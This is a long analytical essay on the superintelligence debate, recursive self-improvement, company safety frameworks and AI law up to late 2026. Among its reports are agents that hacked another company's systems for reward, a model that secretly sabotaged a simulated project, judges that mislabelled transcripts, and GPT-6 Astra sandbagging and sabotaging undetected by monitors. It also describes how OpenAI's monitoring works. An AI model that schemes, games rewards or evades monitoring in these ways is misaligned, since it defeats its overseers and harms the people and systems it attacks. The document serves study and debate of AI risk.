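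### Is the worry premature?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that it might be a problem one day, but nobody had landed there yet, so nobody could usefully work on it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the more practical argument that engineers make a technology safe while they design it, and that nobody could have made jet engines reliable before the jet engine existed.

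Stuart Russell replied to Ng that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. Ng's comparison fits poorly now that AI writes most of the code at a company trying to build much stronger AI, and researchers can study AI's failures directly. LeCun's view has held up better, because developers have found and fixed many faults in working systems. But this approach works only if people can survive the failure and still correct the system, so iterative deployment does not settle the matter.

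In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that superintelligence is still remote. He says that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets AI companies avoid explaining how they would reach superintelligence.

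Experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use and computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

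The agents proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the money unspent. Over dozens of rounds of review, AI reviewers identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approach and knew that AI had written the papers. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.8, although a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Both models now have stronger successors. The study is good evidence that AI could not run a whole research project alone in mid-2026, but it does not show that AI will need many years to do so. AI can also speed up research well before it can do all of it.

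Past forecasts give some idea of whom to trust. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams contrasts this with a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, which described AI up to 2026 surprisingly well. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Kokotajlo's predictions about AI's effects on society were mostly wrong, which he has conceded. People who worry about superintelligence have predicted AI's capabilities better than its effects on society.

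### "None observed"

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) tries to refute the whole case with data. He disputes *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Both rely on the same sequence, from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. El Louadi finds no evidence for any of these steps in the 60 years since Good's paper. Several claims in El Louadi's paper, which appeared in December 2025, soon went out of date.

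| El Louadi's claim | Later evidence | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI has improved itself in a sustained, autonomous way | OpenAI said in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" | Yes |
| Every major new architecture came from people | AI agents devise training methods but did badly at open-ended research in Kirgis and colleagues' tests | Probably |
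| Progress shows no acceleration | METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before | No, at least at Anthropic |
| People buy progress with ever more resources, and AI does not generate it | METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI | Doubtful |
| Nobody has observed strategic misalignment | Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated project | Only for catastrophic cases |

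The acceleration that METR measured began in October 2025, just after El Louadi's data end, and he admits that his data do not rule out later acceleration. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, and Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

His evidence was weaker than it looked even in 2025. The smooth line in his chart of progress plots a predicted error rate, not test results. He calculated that rate from the growth in computing power used for training, using a formula that is itself smooth, so the line could not have shown AI speeding up research even if it had been doing so.

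El Louadi's other chart shows spending on AI rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The smaller gain may be the greater improvement, because a rise of 3.6 points from 90% removes 36% of the errors, while a rise of 16.1 points from 44% removes about 29%.

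El Louadi also gives no source for his claim that catastrophic failure rates have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year. He quotes a review by McKenzie and colleagues that is missing from his reference list.

His broadest argument is that 60 years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But for most of that time no machine could do any AI research, so believers and sceptics alike would have expected no explosion, and those years don't favour either view. The useful evidence comes from the very few years since AI began to do a substantial share of the research.

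### Did early theory aim at the wrong kind of machine?

Early writers on AI risk often imagined an agent that maximises a goal its programmers had written down, and feared that the programmers would leave something out. Language models instead learned human concepts from human writing, and can interpret even a crude instruction humanely, as Thorstad found with GPT-4o.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers can inspect and change every connection in a neural network, test it in thousands of situations and reward exactly the behaviour they want. They say parents have far less control over their children, who mostly turn out decent anyway. Moral judgements also appear throughout the training data and are fairly simple to learn, so Belrose and Pope expect AI to learn them long before it could overpower anyone. They put the chance of a catastrophic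 AI takeover at about 1%.

MIRI replies that it always expected a superintelligence to understand what people value but pursue other goals anyway. MIRI also denies that access to a network's numbers gives developers much control, because developers cannot tell from those numbers what the system is trying to achieve.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thought this reply conceded too little. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), he argued that MIRI's early work had treated specifying human values as a major part of the problem. GPT-4 could already judge outcomes roughly as well as a reasonable person, so developers could use its judgements as a standard. They would still have to make another system adopt it, but Barnett is right that having a standard is progress.

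Events in 2026 gave each side some support. The Hugging Face agents recognised that their attack was unethical and carried it out anyway, which is the gap between knowing and acting that MIRI describes. Google's accidental penalty showed that full access to a network does not guarantee the intended result. But most models behave well most of the time, and the Claude judges that mislabelled transcripts did so to protect recognisably human values, a motive that a paperclip maximiser would not have had.

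How developers train AI also affects which theory fits. Narayanan and Kapoor think training that maximises one score over a long period is especially likely to go wrong, and they expect the resulting agents to be more useless than dangerous. But the Hugging Face agents were trying to get a high score and were competent enough to break into another company's systems. Early theory was poor at predicting how AI would learn about human values, but better at predicting what capable agents might do for a reward.

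### Does the case distract from present harms?

Some critics focus more on who benefits from talk of superintelligence than on whether it is possible. El Louadi draws on Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of surveillance by technology companies. They argue that stories about future machines distract from unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. El Louadi argues that this lets those companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and escape competition and privacy law. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly objects to technology leaders who call superintelligence inevitable and claim that only they can protect people from it.

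In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, and counts at least one such episode a year since 2023. The immediate causes in September were the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. But the attack was a present harm as well as a warning about future ones.

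Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not measure how legislators spend their time or how charities spend their money, where one subject can more easily crowd out another.

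AI companies have mixed motives. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI, which also advertises how powerful its products may become. But companies that sell AI also have reasons to hide its dangers, and the warning may be true whatever the motive. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that AI leaders' calls to slow down are self-serving, but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

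The objection is strongest when applied to particular rules. Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems help with both present and future harms. Licences to build powerful AI, or a ban on models that anyone can download, might help contain a superintelligence but would also protect the largest companies from competitors. People who worry about superintelligence have their own reasons to care about this effect, since a small group could use AI to seize power.

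### Has safety research made AI more dangerous?

The last criticism often comes from people who take the risk seriously. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI on human preferences. They wanted a way to teach goals that nobody could write down. People compare two results, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The method then helped turn language models into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race between AI companies.

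Christiano, one of its inventors, defended the work in 2023. He argued that other researchers would soon have developed something similar, that the work therefore had little effect on the pace of AI, and that later safety research needed this step. Nobody can test what would have happened without it. His defence is plausible because the idea is simple and commercially useful, but that usefulness also makes it very likely that the work sped up AI somewhat.

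Progress in safety can also be hard to tell apart from progress in capabilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests closely track general ability. A company can therefore make its models more capable, as it would have done anyway, and describe the result as safer AI.

Automation makes the problem worse, because an agent that can design training to make a model more honest can probably also design training to make it better at programming. Safeguards also let companies use systems that would otherwise be too unreliable, as when OpenAI restored access to its long-running model. Measuring the danger can reveal useful methods too, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for removing so much evidence from METR's assessment.

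This is a reason to choose safety projects carefully, not to postpone all of them. Companies readily adopt methods that improve their products, so the research that spreads most easily often speeds up AI the most. Laws on incident reporting and factories that can make vaccines quickly do not have this side effect, but they need government support because AI companies have little commercial reason to pay for them.

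## How has the debate changed since the early 2010s?

Most of these criticisms are of arguments that philosophers and one small institute developed between 2010 and 2014, when the main dispute was whether superintelligence was possible at all. People now argue mostly about how fast AI will advance and who should decide. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI discussed the dangers of AI at the United Nations Security Council.

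### Philosophers and one small institute, 2010–2014

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that people will build human-level AI, which will lead to AI smarter than any person and then to superintelligence, which he defined as AI at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expected the first step within centuries and each later step within decades of the one before, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevented it.

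Chalmers also considered keeping new AI inside a sealed, simulated world until people had judged it safe. He concluded that the seal could never be perfect, because people learn nothing about the AI unless some information gets out.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon followed with *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), written at the Singularity Institute (soon renamed MIRI). They saw a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would then produce superintelligence. They argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. The paper already made the case for preparing early, but its forecast covered a period of almost 90 years.

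Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the case for early safety work to the public in 2014. It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The timing helped, since neural networks had begun winning image-recognition contests in 2012 and Google had just bought DeepMind. Many AI researchers were unimpressed, including Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

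### From imagined agents to trained networks, 2015–2022

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who were worried about AI. An accompanying open letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and was mild enough that LeCun signed it alongside Musk and Stephen Hawking. Musk also gave the institute $10 million for research, so academics could now get grants to study AI safety.

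*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, gave researchers practical problems to study. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across a room, hide a mess instead of clearing it up, or try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Nobody has time to check everything the robot does, and its new office may be unlike the place where it trained. Researchers could run experiments on all of these problems without settling whether superintelligence was possible. Hiding the mess is a form of reward hacking, which the Hugging Face agents were also attempting ten years later.

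A second meeting, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced 23 principles for AI, which the Future of Life Institute still describes as its best-known work. One is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Another is that AI that improves or copies itself should be strictly controlled. Hassabis and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever signed the principles. There was no means of enforcing them, and the signatories' companies went on to compete over this kind of AI.

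Safety research gradually shifted from theory to experiments. MIRI had spent years on the mathematics of idealised agents, and in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. OpenAI had released GPT-3 that summer, and Amodei and several colleagues soon left the company and founded Anthropic in 2021. Many safety researchers began working on language models, often for the companies that built them, because outsiders had little access to the strongest systems.

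### From a shared warning to a proposed ban, 2023–2025

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Musk and Bengio signed it, but no leading company stopped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023).

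Two months later, Altman did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Amodei. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement was easy to sign because it contained no call for a pause and no commitments. But after that, critics could no longer say that only outsiders feared extinction.

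OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence was the most ambitious attempt to act on the warning. In July 2023, the company announced the team, promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and set a four-year deadline. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company that plans to make safe superintelligence its only product. The original deadline, July 2027, is eight months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

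In 2025, writers added dates and policy demands to the warning. In March, MacAskill and Moorhouse extended it to risks other than AI takeover. *AI 2027*, published in April, follows an imaginary company month by month as it reaches superintelligence in late 2027, and then gives two endings. In one, the AI kills everyone, and in the other, a small committee ends up controlling it. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and called for an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence.

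The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute, turned this demand into a petition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*. They cited the institute's polling, in which about 64% of Americans said nobody should build superintelligence until it could be proved safe or controllable, and only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The exact figures deserve some caution, because an organisation campaigning for a ban commissioned the poll and few respondents can have thought much about the subject before.

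The second condition, public consent, was the bigger departure. Researchers could in principle reach a technical consensus on their own, but requiring public consent gives everyone else a veto. Neither condition comes with a test, so people could disagree about whether it had been met. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

Tegmark concluded that people in AI safety had split into two camps, one that wants to race to superintelligence "safely" and one that opposes the race. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* quotes him and complains that the first camp has most of the money and influence in effective altruism.

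### The companies ask for a slowdown, 2026

At the start of 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, Amodei dismissed much of the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 as exaggerated and expressed in language that recalled religion or science fiction, but he thought the real danger was now considerably closer. Semafor adds that he thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published a warning the previous December that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it.

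On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* and asked the world to prepare the option of slowing or briefly pausing the most advanced AI development. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it would not commit to stopping alone, because that would mainly change which company was in front. It admitted that verification would be hard, since training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Countries took decades to build comparable arrangements for nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not think there was that much time.

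Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer, because nobody could yet meet these conditions. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he did not think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. The business professor Ethan Mollick was kinder. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes him describing the document as some navel-gazing, some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

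Many of the people building AI shared the concern. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees, according to a copy of the list posted online (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them and OpenAI 330, and almost a quarter signed anonymously. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*.

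The debate became much more prominent after the Hugging Face attack. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, but Coxon reached a far larger audience.

Days later, Amodei (2026) published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. People will be able to check this forecast by September 2027. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that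 Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing down.

Governments joined in the same month. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing before release and for countries to explore a new international institution that could bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) does not include the United States or China among the signatories. Two days later Altman told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new structure for global governance. By then the companies were asking for more international control than the US government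 was.

Chan and colleagues' paper on intelligence explosions appeared at the end of September. Its models draw heavily on earlier work, but its list of authors was new. Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who work for direct competitors, joined Hinton and Bengio in asking governments to prepare ways to slow or pause automated AI research. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider an explosion far from certain but think there would be little time to respond once it began. According to Dong Jing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Hinton wrote in October that the idea is old and that many leading researchers have only recently come to think it could happen soon.

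### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature three years earlier, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, lists three charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

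The signatories agree on very little else. Soares signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Giansiracusa also signed, as did Pinker, who had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a projection of male psychology. Pinker could sign without changing his mind because the statement attributes the warning about AI escaping control to Anthropic. People can sign it because they fear superintelligence or because they think Anthropic exaggerates the danger for profit.

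The Future of Life Institute backed the campaign, and Tegmark signed. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which warned that the company "may imminently" reach its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. This supports the first charge, at least as a description of what Anthropic does. But the institute goes too far when it writes that "experts agree" the pursuit of self-improving AI will rapidly create uncontrollable systems. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed considered automated AI research a severe risk, which does not mean they expected to lose control.

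Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a careful company at the front can pull its rivals towards safer practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing these effects. Nobody outside the company can easily check which effect is larger. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

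Amodei said Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. In September he had compared Amodei's first plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrected the 50 to 85. On his optimistic assumption that superintelligence is six generations of Claude away, the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

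### How did early predictions turn out?

Bostrom noted in 2014 that programs for the board game Go were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the human champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, less than three years later.

Shane Legg's forecast has held up much better. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He now gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance before 2028, which is close to his earlier estimate, although the new milestone may be easier to reach. Many others, including the heads of several laboratories, have moved towards his dates, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still expect a much longer wait.

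Early writers also spent a lot of effort on whether an AI could talk its way out of a sealed computer. Chalmers was right that such seals tend to leak, as OpenAI found before the Hugging Face attack. But developers mostly connected their AI to the internet because that made it more useful, rather than trying to seal it in as early writers had assumed they would.

Parts of *AI 2027* can already be checked. In the scenario, a fictional company improves its algorithms twice as fast with AI's help in late 2026, and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close, though METR measured the models rather than the algorithms and did not attribute all of the speedup to AI. The group behind the scenario moved its dates later during 2025 and has since moved them earlier again. In the title of a November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the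 group writes that the intelligence explosion will probably come "in 2027 After All".

### Who changed their mind?

| Person | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell | The Singularity Institute's arguments were weak, and AI could remain a passive tool (2012) | Risks from advanced AI deserve to be a top priority for donors (2016) |
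| Geoffrey Hinton | AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away | It could come much sooner (2023) |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Machines were nowhere near human thought | AI may soon surpass people, which terrified him (2023) |
| Sam Altman | The call for a pause lacked technical detail (2023) | OpenAI was considering slowing down (2026) |
| Dario Amodei | Slowing down made little sense (2023) | Developers must slow down (2026) |
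| Nick Bostrom | The dangers of superintelligence demanded great caution (2014) | The best delay is often short, if only people now alive count (2026) |

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. He was partly persuaded by how easily digital systems share what they learn. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, and Clark and his co-author thank him for comments on the June paper.

Amodei says he changed his mind because researchers can now make better use of extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act or deceive, so he thought studying alignment on them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine". Ord similarly argues that work done too far ahead of a danger may miss its target, but this explains only why technical research had to wait. Governments could have used those three years to work out how to verify a slowdown,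 which Amodei now needs for his plan.

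## What preparation is in place at the end of 2026?

Most existing preparation consists of promises AI companies have made about their own future systems. Under these "if-then commitments", if a system reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work continues. Companies that make them don't have to restrict harmless models on a guess, the way OpenAI restricted GPT-2. People who disagree about when or whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

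The arrangement fails if tests miss the capability, if nobody has worked out the safeguards in time, or if the company breaks its promise because a rival is close behind. It also depends on the pace of progress. Suppose safeguards take six months to build, and AI takes eight months to get from an early-warning threshold to a dangerous one. The company then has two months to spare. If the pace doubles, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, the eight months become four, and the company must stop for two months or break its promise.

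### What the companies have promised

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

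OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI only has to tighten security. The next level, Critical, means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. The second sign would come very late, because after three months at that speed OpenAI would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

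The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. At these thresholds, Google plans tighter security and a safety review before large-scale internal use.

Some of the promises have weakened. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The Future of Life Institute says that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development and removed key tripwires for recursive self-improvement. The institute is campaigning against Anthropic, but Anthropic's own statement in June that it would not commit to stopping unilaterally supports the claim about pausing. Anthropic may therefore soon reach its threshold for AI-driven acceleration without having promised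 to stop.

In 2025, OpenAI changed its promise not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). That change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating measured the risk left after safeguards, and OpenAI still has to show that its safeguards reduce the danger enough. A more important change is a new clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. One company's caution achieves less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, but if every company had such a clause, the least careful one would largely set the standard for all of them.

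OpenAI also had not yet worked out its response to Critical models, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version. The company's only firm rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

That rule became relevant 16 months later, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

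On a strict reading of its framework, OpenAI should have halted development, because it had published no safeguard standard for Critical models. Instead it paused only the Astra work that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", and that the new requirements were the missing standard. But it was still writing that standard after the model existed, and then judged its own compliance. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

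OpenAI did slow its development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly in response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It also isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training runs in which models used tools.

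The new monitoring uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in that hour, even though it is a short time for a human investigation.

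On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never tried. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI also has other defences, such as closer monitoring of risky accounts.

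OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the company's monitors missed.

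Astra did this on instruction, and it behaved better than Sol in most other tests. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. That is encouraging, but a model whose reasoning reveals less might be flagged less often for the same behaviour. OpenAI had therefore come to rely more on monitoring while its models were becoming harder to monitor.

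### Who was in charge of the assessment?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

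In both accounts, senior staff with separate subjects now share the work, and the dispute is mostly about whether they still form a team. Specialists may understand their own subjects better, but the Hugging Face attack combined hacking ability, cooperation between agents and weak oversight, and people who each handle one subject could easily miss that combination. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. The reorganisation did not by itself change who makes that decision.

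### An outside test of Astra

The UK AI Security Institute published outside evidence of Astra's abilities on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
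|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), which also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore measure capability and don't show what a member of the public could do with Astra. They support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

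They also show a weakness in if-then commitments, which need tests hard enough to measure the next model. The institute spent five months building this test, and the models solved it the first time it was used. Astra had already scored 100% on an established test of turning known software flaws into attacks, so OpenAI had to build another. A test that every new model passes can confirm that the models have crossed a threshold, but not how far past it they are.

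### What the law adds

A company can change a voluntary promise, so some governments have begun to put parts of these frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which makes if-then commitments legally enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

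New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of any covered company's yearly revenue, and a few weeks' lead in AI could be worth far more.

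Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by following a code of practice published in July 2025.

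Systems that a company uses only internally remain the largest gap. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI used for research inside companies or do not specify what companies must measure. California, for instance, asks companies for regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not say which measurements to include. The European rules mainly concern models that developers place on the market. Yet OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and it was not using them where the agents were running.

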